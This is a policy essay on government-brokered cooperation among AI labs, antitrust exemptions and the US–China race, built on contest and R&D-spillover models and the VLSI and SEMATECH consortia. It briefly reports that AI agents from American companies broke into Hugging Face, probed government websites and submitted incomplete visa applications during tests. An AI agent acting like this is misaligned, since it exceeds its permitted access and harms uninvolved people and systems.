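Appeals to international rivalry are common in Washington. In its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI for scientific discovery, with an order that describes America as in "a race for global technology dominance" (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025)).

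The labs have also cooperated against China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies had begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors who were using the outputs of American models to train their own. Bloomberg called this a rare collaboration.

Ten days later, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to comment on the arrangement itself. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said his team wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" and that he was open to "creative solutions". He also said the division had to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

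The labs got a much cooler reception in September, when they proposed slowing down together. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC dismissed the idea of an exemption as moat-digging, and subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay. This contrast fits the claim that rivalry is the easier reason to accept, but it isn't a fair test, because the conduct differed as well as the reason. Sharing data about suspicious accounts carries little antitrust risk whatever the motive, while agreeing to slow down carries a great deal. The labs also had a commercial reason to act in April, since a cheap copy of a model takes customers from the original. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's public models in 2025 for safety reasons, without needing China as a reason.

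The Schiff–Banks bill is better evidence because it would apply one exemption to both agreed slowdowns and data sharing to stop Chinese copying. An attorney general could challenge a slowdown on the grounds that it helps China, but that argument would rarely work against the data sharing. So even under a law that permits slowdowns, cooperation against China would have firmer legal support than a slowdown because of the rivalry between the two countries.

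The officials who would judge such agreements are now also responsible for national leadership in AI. Ferguson sits on the Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in an October 13 memorandum that mentions safeguarding American leadership in AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force coordinates the department's AI cases and can ask to hear about investigations before they open. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* identifies the associate attorney general, one of the task force's co-chairs, as Stanley Woodward, who also heads the Antitrust Division.

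This could make the two agencies more willing to excuse cooperation that seems likely to strengthen the country. But Trump picked Ferguson for the force less than three weeks after the moat-digging speech, which does not suggest that he wants to set antitrust law aside. So far, officials have mostly treated rivalry with China as a reason to keep the labs competing at full speed. The argument works only if officials conclude that one combined effort would be more likely to win than several separate ones, and few have said so publicly.

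### What the reports would show

How a report is used depends on who reads it. If a lab reports that its new model broke into half the networks in a test without help, a safety official sees a reason to delay the release. An intelligence official sees a useful tool and learns which company to ask for it.

Many of those who read the confidential reports under the current arrangements work in defence or intelligence. The White House order of June 2 made the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency, one of the officials who set up the testing scheme. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, will build the force's system for labs to report incidents. Even CAISI, a civilian body, lists understanding international competition among its purposes.

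The incident system would reveal less than this suggests. It is supposed to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems, so officials would learn mainly about failures, not about which lab has the most chips or how soon its next model will be ready.

The government can also compare the labs more simply, by buying their products and finding out for itself which works best. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security.

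Confidential reports would add the most information about things a customer can't see, such as unreleased models, planned training runs and computing power. A broker needs this information to enforce a speed limit. A broker that learned only about incidents would be harder for defence planners to misuse, but it couldn't tell whether labs were keeping to the limit.

### From safety to direction

Aschenbrenner gives an example of how a coordination channel could come to be used for a different purpose. In 2023, leading labs made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. He expects the labs to agree to a merger in much the same way, "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", once the government decides it needs one.

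Security could have a similar effect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and cites this danger to explain the growing calls for deeper government involvement. To keep spies out, Aschenbrenner would have the government vet researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. Officials who protected a lab this way would also decide who could work there and where, giving them much of the control they would need to direct it.

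Safety research can also be used in a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario where the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven features to make the project less dangerous. These features would be valuable if the government did centralise development, but they could also make the decision to centralise easier to defend.

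The events of 2026 include examples of orders passing through safety channels, but none of resources doing so. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, said that officials immediately told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and make sure it didn't happen again. This was a security official's order to a lab, but its purpose was to repair damage.

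The December 3 meeting with the accord's signatories also went slightly beyond safety controls. According to the White House statement that CNA reported, officials and companies discussed recent AI discoveries relevant to cryptography and repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Codes matter a great deal to intelligence agencies, so officials could plausibly ask for help breaking them at later meetings. But the risk that such discoveries could endanger banks and hospitals is an equally natural reason to discuss them.

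The Genesis Mission does combine resources, but that was its purpose from the start. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes it as an attempt to join the government's efforts with those of technology companies and universities and turn government data into scientific discoveries. This is evidence that a government that wants to combine resources can announce the plan openly, without disguising it as a safety measure or waiting for a safety body to change its function.

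Existing safety channels would need new powers to move chips or researchers between labs. The Schiff–Banks bill would supply some of these by letting labs help each other with staff, software and hardware to deal with the risks it lists, including dangerous AI in Chinese hands. A court might not accept that labs had pooled their chips exclusively to reduce that risk. But an administration that wanted the pooling would be unlikely to object, and the bill doesn't require its approval.

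### Whose aims the effort would serve

Governments can have reasons to race that companies lack. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, and so a 10 percent risk to human survival if it builds it. If the government holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers any outcome of that as bad as losing control of its own. A government that puts its own survival first would go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20. A company that mainly wanted profits might have been willing to wait if its competitors did too.

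The Pentagon's stated goal for AI sounds very close to the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman describe. On November 13, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, as saying that the mission was "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain".

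However, "super intelligence" here means AI in general, and the office's programmes continue as before. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to build superintelligence from the more ordinary wish to keep a general lead in technology. When they wrote in December 2024, they considered the second view dominant in American politics. Most official statements from 2026 fit it at least as well as they fit the first.

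The Pentagon is also pursuing superiority through separate suppliers. The companies with access to its classified networks now have military customers, so they already serve security aims without a merger or a pacing agreement. Forethought expects the government to be heavily involved in AGI for national security reasons, but argues that it can use defence contracts and partnerships instead of a single project. Anyone who argues that coordination creates a national competitor therefore has to explain why a government that can buy from rival labs would want to combine them. Aschenbrenner answers that scattered labs can't keep their secrets or build a large enough lead. Whether combined labs would move faster is a separate question.

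### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration stated its motive most plainly when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. He gave it the job of organising federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement also promised to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Clayton runs the force with Ferguson, Michael and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

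The force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. If the count starts with Trump's announcement, they are due on February 1, 2027. Stan counts from October 15, when the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, which would make the deadline February 12. At that meeting, the members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

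The task force's leaders have described aims that include both competition and oversight. "The goal is to make sure that we continue to win," Kupor said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, adding that America should do so responsibly. He argued against a broad slowdown because adversaries would carry on. But he also said officials would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, and he wanted the government to be able to check auditors' findings and punish violations. Clayton said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", but that he didn't want to hold developers back. The task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

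These statements are good evidence that the administration wants to lead, and that it would judge any pacing agreement partly by its effect on China. They also suggest a problem for a broker that relied on this administration. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state does better to race if it is sure its rival will, and Kupor's remark about adversaries comes close to expressing that certainty.

The statements are much weaker evidence about what coordination would do. Politicians promise national leadership for almost any technology policy, including policies meant to restrain companies, because the promise attracts support. The same administration has delayed individual labs' models. And if officials reject a slowdown for the sake of leadership, the result so far is several labs racing separately, with no coordination to turn into a national effort. The February recommendations will be more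 informative than these statements, particularly if they cover who may read incident reports and whether labs should share anything besides information about threats.

### A speed limit pools nothing

Supporters of pacing can reply that slowing the labs down would not merge them into one competitor. Under a legal waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, each lab would keep its own chips, researchers, models and customers. The labs would still compete on price and quality and try to hire each other's best people. The White House accord is even further from pooling, since it leaves each company to run its own controls.

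Forethought describes a similar arrangement as one way to get the benefits of several projects without a reckless race. Separate companies would do the work, but a central body would have to approve any training run for a significantly more capable AI. Forethought thinks regulating the race between Western labs is fairly feasible, though it says one way its overall guess could be wrong is that good regulation is difficult. It also lists antitrust law among the pressures that keep labs from merging. An antitrust exemption for sharing staff and hardware would weaken that pressure, but a legal limit on the pace of development would not.

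The government may also want control over its own labs as much as it wants a lead abroad. In 2026, American companies' agents broke into Hugging Face, probed government websites and filed visa applications, and officials had to deal with the consequences. A president who thinks fears of an AI takeover are a hoax can still dislike companies that cause such trouble, or that become too powerful for the government to restrain. The force's leaders threatened American labs in October, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

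But a wish for control doesn't always lead to a speed limit. Control is also one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a national project, since he wants a government chain of command in charge instead of chief executives. Officials might decide that several competing labs are easier to control because each needs the government's goodwill, or that a single project is easier because they would have only one to watch.

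The reply is strongest when the law sets a limit and gives the broker no power to move resources between labs. Even then, a limit that officials can suspend might last only while they feel safely ahead of China. Forethought's concern about pausing a national project applies here too, because a government that had justified the limit as a way to stay ahead would struggle to keep it once the lead began to shrink. If the limit were suspended, the labs would go back to racing as separate companies, unless the law had also let them pool their chips and staff.

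## Whether combined labs would race harder than separate ones

If a law let the labs pool their chips and staff, the combined project would be bigger than any one lab but would have fewer rivals. Forethought says it is unclear whether this would speed up or slow down the United States in its race with China. The simple models economists have long used to study contests and joint research can't predict what the labs would do, but they show what the answer depends on.

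### Five labs and one prize

*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes the Tullock contest, its leading example, as a common way to study research races. Each contestant exerts effort to win a prize worth V, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A lab that supplies a fifth of the effort has a one-in-five chance of winning. Its effort costs the same whether it wins or loses.

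Suppose four American labs and one foreign lab compete. If a lab spends *e* and the other four together spend *E*, its expected gain is V*e*/(*e* + *E*) − *e*. It spends more until another dollar raises its expected winnings by just a dollar, which happens when V*E*/(*e* + *E*)² = 1. The labs are all alike, so *E* = 4*e*, which gives 4V/(25*e*) = 1. Each lab therefore spends 0.16V. The four American labs spend a total of 0.64V, and all five spend 0.80V.

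If the American labs merge and the prize stays the same, there are only two contestants. Then *E* = *e*, the equation becomes V/4*e* = 1, and each side spends 0.25V. American effort falls from 0.64V to 0.25V because the labs no longer spend money on beating each other. The foreign lab's effort rises from 0.16V to 0.25V because it faces less opposing effort. Total effort falls to 0.50V.

The merger saves the Americans money but lowers the chance that an American lab wins from 80 to 50 percent. A government that cared only about beating the foreign lab would keep its own labs separate, which is roughly what American officials have favoured so far.

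The labs would gain from merging only if all four took part. In a contest between *n* equal labs, each expects a net gain of V/*n*². Two of the five labs expect 0.08V between them when separate but only 0.063V if they merge, because the three outsiders benefit from having fewer competitors. Three labs would also lose slightly by merging (0.111V instead of 0.12V), while four would gain (0.25V instead of 0.16V). *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) also finds that the profitability of a merger depends on the number of contestants. If labs are in this position, they may need a government to bring in the last one.

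### What a bigger prize would change

People who fear a national competitor would object that the prize wouldn't stay the same, because a government may have more at stake than a company. So let the merged side value winning at *k* times V, while the foreign lab still values it at V. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general formula for contestants with unequal valuations. For two contestants, it gives these results:

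- The merged side spends V × (*k*/(1 + *k*))².
- The foreign lab spends V × *k*/(1 + *k*)².
- Total effort is V × *k*/(1 + *k*).

American effort returns to its old level of 0.64V when *k*/(1 + *k*) is 0.8, which happens when *k* is 4. Total effort returns to 0.80V at the same point. The threshold equals the number of labs that merged, so if six labs merged against one foreign lab, *k* would have to exceed 6 for effort to rise above its pre-merger level.

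The threshold is lower if the foreign side also comes to value winning more. If both sides value it at *k* times V, each spends *k*V/4. Total effort passes its old level when *k* exceeds 1.6, and American effort does so when *k* exceeds 2.56.

| Situation | American effort | Foreign effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate American labs | 0.64V | 0.16V | 0.80V |
| Merged, same prize | 0.25V | 0.25V | 0.50V |
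| Merged, prize doubles for the Americans | 0.44V | 0.22V | 0.67V |
| Merged, prize quadruples for the Americans | 0.64V | 0.16V | 0.80V |
| Merged, prize doubles for both sides | 0.50V | 0.50V | 1.00V |
| Merged, prize triples for both sides | 0.75V | 0.75V | 1.50V |

The threshold also falls if the foreign contestant was already a determined state before the merger. If it valued winning at 2V from the start, the general formula implies that the four separate American labs would spend only about 0.40V between them, because each would have less hope of winning. A merged project would spend more than that, and raise total effort too, once *k* passed 1.6. The threshold of 4 therefore depends on the foreign side initially valuing winning no more than an American company does.

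These comparisons all assume that the merger makes the government keener to win. But a government can also become keener without a merger, and can raise the prize for separate labs through contracts and subsidies. If the prize doubled for all five separate labs, total effort would be 1.60V, compared with 1.00V after a merger at the same doubled prize, because two contestants put in less total effort than five at any given prize. Anyone who blames coordination for a harder race has to show that it made the government keener, and that the government wouldn't have backed separate labs just as eagerly.

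### Cheaper effort and duplicated work

Pooling could also reduce the cost of effort, for example by letting four labs run a failed experiment once instead of four times. Suppose it halves the merged side's cost, so that the merged side maximises V*P* − *e*/2, where *P* is its chance of winning. Doubling this payoff doesn't change which level of effort is best, and it gives 2V*P* − *e*, the payoff of a contestant with ordinary costs that values the prize at 2V. Halving the cost therefore has the same effect on effort as doubling *k*. The merged side would put in 0.44V of effort at a cost of 0.22V. If its cost halved and its prize also doubled, *k* would in effect be 4, and American effort would return to its original level.

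The 0.64V of American effort also includes any work the four labs duplicate. If they all ran the same experiments, their useful effort would be only 0.16V, and the American frontier would advance only as fast as one lab could push it. The merged lab spends 0.25V, so it would advance faster even with no bigger prize. If half of what each additional lab does is new, the four labs together produce 0.40V of useful effort, and the merged lab overtakes them when *k* exceeds about 1.7. The threshold is 4 only if the labs never duplicate each other's work.

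The order in which labs act could push the threshold the other way. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests*, when contestants choose their effort in turn, after seeing earlier choices, even a few can together spend almost the whole value of the prize. With only two contestants, the result is the same as when they choose simultaneously. If five labs that watched each other closely spent 0.90V in total, a merged project would have to value the prize at 9V to bring total effort back to that level.

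A government could also direct several labs as one contestant without merging them. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) shows that the best number of entries for cooperating firms depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. In the basic Tullock contest, splitting the same effort among four projects makes no difference to their combined chance of winning. If extra effort in one project brings diminishing returns, several projects do better. American labs that remain separate could therefore still be acting as one national competitor.

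### What the contest leaves out

This calculation is only an illustration. Its contestants choose their effort once, have unlimited money and start from equal positions. Most importantly, they make no choices about safety, and their effort can't cause a disaster. Less total effort doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because a merged lab might put its entire 0.25V into speed or spend half of it on making its models safer.

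In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more teams usually mean more danger.

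The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because they can put the extra resources into safety work as well as speed. A merger reduces the number of firms and gives the merged one more resources, so it could make development both faster and safer. Whether few enough firms would remain for it to be safer would depend partly on the number of foreign firms.

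Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the number of labs could matter. In it, four or five racing labs devote 95 percent of their computing power to making models more capable and finish the takeoff period in 14.6 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Two racing labs devote 11 percent to this and take 27.7 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but if one of the five labs were foreign and otherwise like the rest, merging the other four would reduce the number of racing labs from five to two.

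This comparison overstates how much a merger would slow takeoff. Gan gives every lab the same computing power however many labs there are, so going from five labs to two removes three labs' chips, which a real merger would keep. If the merged lab had all four labs' chips and still used 11 percent for this research, Gan's formula gives it a takeoff period of about 19 months instead of 28. Pooling the chips would then undo about two-thirds of the slowdown from having fewer labs. The result would also change if the merged lab chose a different percentage.

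Fewer contestants may also find it easier to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that pacing is easier to sustain when the contestants care more about the distant future. Governments might therefore sustain it more easily than companies if they plan further ahead. But the firms in the model want only profits, and a government that wanted a military advantage might behave very differently.

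### Joint research and spillovers

The contest model assumes that labs learn nothing from each other's work. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models the case where they do. Two firms that sell the same product each choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research that cuts a firm's own cost per unit by *x* also cuts its rival's by β*x*, free of charge. The spillover, β, ranges from 0 (the rival learns nothing) to 1 (the rival's cost falls by as much as the firm's own).

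If β is below one-half, a firm's research makes its rival sell less, because the firm's own costs fall much more than the rival's. If β is above one-half, the rival sells more. Separate firms ignore this effect on each other's profits, while firms that set their research budgets together do less research when it would hurt their partner and more when it would help.

The amount of research each firm does in equilibrium is

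G*s* / (4.5*b*γ − *s*(1 + β)).

G is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost per unit before research. The price falls by *b* for each unit sold, and γ sets how quickly research becomes expensive. The two cases differ only in *s*, which is 2 − β for separate firms and 1 + β for firms that coordinate their research. A higher *s* always means more research. Coordination therefore increases research only when β is above one-half, because that is when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β.

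The next table shows how much each firm's research cuts its own cost per unit when G = 100, *b* = 1 and γ = 2. The firms in the middle column coordinate only research and still compete for customers. Those in the last column also set production together, as a merged company would.

| Spillover (β) | Separate | Joint research budgets | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 26.1 |
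| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 37.8 |

Merged firms do more research than firms that coordinate only their research, because they can keep more of the benefit instead of passing it to customers as lower prices. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's (1990) correction to their article states that a full merger increases research once spillovers exceed about 0.41. This ranking isn't universal. In *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), either a merger or a joint venture may be more likely to innovate, depending on whether an innovation adds more to the merged firm's profit or to the partners' combined profits.

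Cooperation can also raise the spillover. The 1990 correction notes that members of a research agreement learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them, and that the spillover, β, reaches 1 if integrated laboratories share everything. If the same firms have a natural spillover of 0.3, each does 25 units of research when they work separately. If they set their budgets together but share nothing extra, each does only 18. If they also share everything, each does 40 and gets the full benefit of its partner's 40.

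Labs that agree only on how much research to do, as in a pacing agreement, have no reason to do more of it unless they already learn a lot from each other. If they also pool their findings, cooperation may speed them up even if very little leaked between them before.

Partial sharing could have some of the same effect. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* studies firms that run both joint and separate research projects, and finds that the information they share helps both kinds of project. If AI labs exchanged safety findings that also made models more capable, each lab could use them to race faster. One example could be a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably, which would also make the model more useful to customers.

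### How much AI labs learn from each other

Nobody appears to have measured β for AI labs. *R&D spillovers and the case for industrial policy in an open economy* (Leahy and Neary, 1999) cites Wolfgang Keller's estimates for other industries, which put spillovers at 20 to 50 percent between industries in the same country and 50 to 95 percent between countries within an industry. Competing labs in one country fit neither group, and the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold anyway.

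According to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, spillovers tend to be larger for general research than for developing a specific product, and larger when products are standardised. By that reasoning, a better way to train language models should spread quickly. Rivals would gain less from the engineering behind one company's coding agent, or from a model its developer never releases.

The labs' small leads over each other and the copying of models through their outputs suggest large spillovers. But labs with similar chips and similarly skilled researchers may make the same discoveries independently, so a close race doesn't prove they learn from each other.

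How long a discovery stays useful matters as much as how fast it leaks. If rivals can copy a finding after four months and it stays useful for a year, they benefit for eight months, so the spillover is roughly two-thirds. If something better replaces it after six months, they benefit for only two, and the spillover is one-third. With a four-month delay, the spillover is above one-half only if the finding stays useful for more than eight months. Faster AI research might therefore reduce spillovers by making discoveries obsolete sooner, unless it also helped rivals copy them faster. Spillovers are probably above one-half for basic methods that last for years and below it for much of the work on a single model, but this is a guess.

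The 1988 model also has no foreign competitor. If findings leak abroad as easily as Keller's estimates suggest, Chinese labs would get some of the benefits of pooled American research. The model's firms do research to sell more of a product, not to win a race. It can show why companies might want to do more research together, but not how determined a government would be to beat another country.

### Why governments back their own firms

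*International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) explains why a government might subsidise research or exports even if it cared only about national income. In an industry with few competitors and high profits, a subsidy can win the home firm a larger share of those profits. The government moves before the firms do, so the foreign firm knows its rival will produce more and cuts back its own plans. If both governments subsidise their firms, they can end up jointly worse off than if neither had.

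A simplified example with a subsidy on output shows how this works. One American and one foreign company sell the same product in a third country. The price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two companies sell in total, and each unit costs $10 to make. Without subsidies, each company sells 30 units at $40 and earns $900. If the American government pays its company $18 per unit, the company sells 42 units, the foreign company cuts back to 24, and the price falls to $34. The United States then earns $1,008 after subtracting the cost of the subsidy, and the other country earns $576.

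| | Foreign government pays nothing | Foreign government subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| US government pays nothing | US $900, other country $900 | US $576, other country $1,008 |
| US government subsidises | US $1,008, other country $576 | US $648, other country $648 |

Each government does better by subsidising, whether or not the other does. But when both subsidise, each earns $648 instead of the $900 it would earn if neither did, so they are in the same position as the tempted labs described earlier. Each government therefore has a reason to make its companies race harder than they would by themselves, which supports the fear of a national competitor.

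But the subsidy helps the country only because the foreign company cuts back, and a rival in an AI race may not. In the two-sided contest, doubling the American side's effective prize raises its effort from 0.25V to 0.44V, while foreign effort falls only from 0.25V to 0.22V. The Americans then win two-thirds of the time. If winning is worth V to the country, its expected gain, net of effort, drops from 0.25V to 0.22V. A government would therefore lose by backing its champion this way unless winning was worth more to the country than to the company. A rival state that feared for its survival might not cut back at all.

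Leahy and Neary add research spillovers to the kind of rivalry Spencer and Brander studied, and find that cooperation can lead home firms to do more research than is best for their own country. In their model, home firms in two different industries each face a foreign competitor and learn from each other's research. Even without cooperating, the firms tend to do too much research because they hope to make their foreign rivals produce less. Cooperation can add to this excess, and a government that cared only about the firms' profits might do better to tax research than to subsidise it. AI labs compete with each other as well as with foreign labs, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it shows that governments don't always have an economic reason to push cooperating firms to do more research.

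### When each side is right

Supporters of pacing are right that limiting each lab's speed would slow the race if the labs otherwise stay separate. Such a limit gives no lab a bigger prize, cheaper research or access to its rivals' findings, the changes that make combined labs race harder in these models. Even a merger could slow the race if the prize stayed commercial, the foreign side wasn't alarmed, and the labs hadn't been duplicating much of each other's work.

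Combined labs would race harder, as the critics argue, if three changes happened together. Suppose a merger halves the cost of research and doubles the value of winning to the Americans, and the foreign side then also values winning twice as much. American effort rises from 0.64V with separate labs to 0.89V, and total effort rises from 0.80V to 1.33V. With only two of these changes, American effort would not rise above its old level. A national project justified by a foreign threat could easily bring all three, because officials would pool chips to save money, promise to do whatever it takes to win, and alarm the other country with that promise.

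If the labs had been duplicating much of each other's work, the critics' argument would depend on fewer of these changes. If the government was about to back every lab separately, combining them could still reduce racing. So in designing a broker, whether the labs talk to each other matters less than whether they may share capability research and computing power, and what the government says the cooperation is for.

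## What earlier government-brokered cooperation between rivals produced

Governments have arranged cooperation between competing companies before, and the results are a rough check on the models. Japan and the United States each brought chipmakers together to beat foreign competitors. American nuclear operators, backed by a federal regulator, began inspecting each other after an accident. American carmakers worked together on pollution controls and were sued over it. In 2020, the federal government used emergency powers to let medical suppliers plan together.

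### Japan's chip project

In the 1970s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) led a joint project to help Japanese companies catch up with American chipmakers. The project worked on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting many thousands of transistors on one chip. Five competitors took part: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts the cost at about 70 billion yen (roughly $288 million) over four years from 1976, of which the government paid 29 billion yen.

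The companies cooperated through a research association, a legal form that a 1961 law had created for joint projects. MITI had already used such associations to compete with American industry. In the early 1960s, when nearly all logic chips were American-made, one association aimed to have Japanese companies make all of Japan's logic chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

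The VLSI association went further than MITI's other associations by putting researchers from all five companies in one laboratory, together with scientists from a government institute. The companies didn't need to file reports, because their engineers and the government's scientists could see each other's work. The companies mostly shared knowledge about how to make finer circuits, and each still sold its own chips.

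The museum's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* calls the project highly successful, though a museum of Japanese semiconductors might be expected to view it favorably. Japanese chipmakers won a much larger share of the world market in the early 1980s, but that doesn't show how much the joint laboratory contributed.

The project also caused a major trade dispute with the United States, where critics accused the Japanese government of "targeting" the industry. In 1987, American chipmakers and the US government formed their own consortium. This resembles the case in the contest model where one side combines its companies and the other side then values winning more.

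### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in August 1987 to improve their manufacturing. The Defense Department was worried about depending on foreign suppliers, and Congress let it match the members' contributions with up to $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe how the consortium worked and try to measure its effect on members' research.

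Only US-owned companies could join, and SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its Texas site for six to 30 months. The companies therefore disclosed manufacturing methods to each other, but SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips, and members could do any other research. The joint research act of 1984 had already loosened antitrust restrictions on such ventures.

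SEMATECH initially tried to keep its results from American non-members as well as foreign companies. A manufacturer that developed equipment with its help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. After fierce criticism, SEMATECH suspended this rule in 1991, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. Small companies also objected to the fees. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 percent of its sales, while one with $3 billion would have paid half a percent.

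Irwin and Klenow consider two ways SEMATECH could have affected its members' research spending. It might have raised spending by committing members to do more research that also helps their rivals, which companies tend to neglect. Or it might have lowered spending, without reducing what members learned, by letting them share the results of one experiment instead of each paying for its own.

To find out which effect was stronger, they used data on 71 American chipmakers from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 founding members. They compared research spending as a share of sales between members and non-members, allowing for each company's age, its usual spending, its spending the previous year, and anything that affected the whole industry in a given year.

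SEMATECH membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points of sales over the full period, and by about 1.8 points in the data from 1980 onwards. Irwin and Klenow take 1.4 points as a rough average. In 1991, the members in their data spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6 percent of sales. They would have spent about 12 percent, or $2.5 billion, without SEMATECH. The $300 million saving was about 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

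This was a cut compared with what members would otherwise have spent. Their actual research spending rose from an average of 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, but non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

In Irwin and Klenow's model, members might spend less on research because SEMATECH's research replaces some of their own. Suppose a dollar of SEMATECH's research is worth *θ* dollars of a company's own research. If 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government doubles the total, SEMATECH spends 28 percent of one member's sales. That replaces 28*θ* percent of sales in each member's own research. Counting the 1 percent fee, each member's total research spending falls by 28*θ* − 1 percent of sales.

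For this to equal 1.4 percent, *θ* must be about 0.09. At that value, SEMATECH's research was worth far less per dollar than a company's own. But each dollar a member contributed came with $27 from the other members and the government, so it still replaced $2.40 of the member's own research spending.

The estimate is far from certain, because it rests on only 32 annual observations of member companies after SEMATECH began. It also can't show whether SEMATECH changed what non-members spent. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the effect small and marginally significant. "Marginally" seems harsh, because the four main estimates are all more than 2.5 times their standard errors, and the usual threshold is two. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect and two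 reported a cut.

It is even harder to tell whether SEMATECH helped American companies beat Japanese ones. The American industry recovered after 1987, but the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery. They found that members' profits rose relative to non-members', as the sharing explanation predicts, but their productivity results were too imprecise to be useful.

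SEMATECH also changed direction within a few years. It spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, but about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose of developing better ways to make chips. Both kinds of work were meant to strengthen American industry, so the change only weakly supports the fear that a safety body would become a national project. But it shows that even large members with a say in a consortium may be unable to keep it to its original task.

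### Why Japanese consortia raised research spending

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found the opposite effect on research spending. They compared companies by how often they took part in many government-sponsored consortia in Japan. Frequent participation led companies to spend more on research and get more out of what they spent. Part of the gain came from learning more from their partners. The findings held up when they allowed for the possibility that productive companies joined more consortia.

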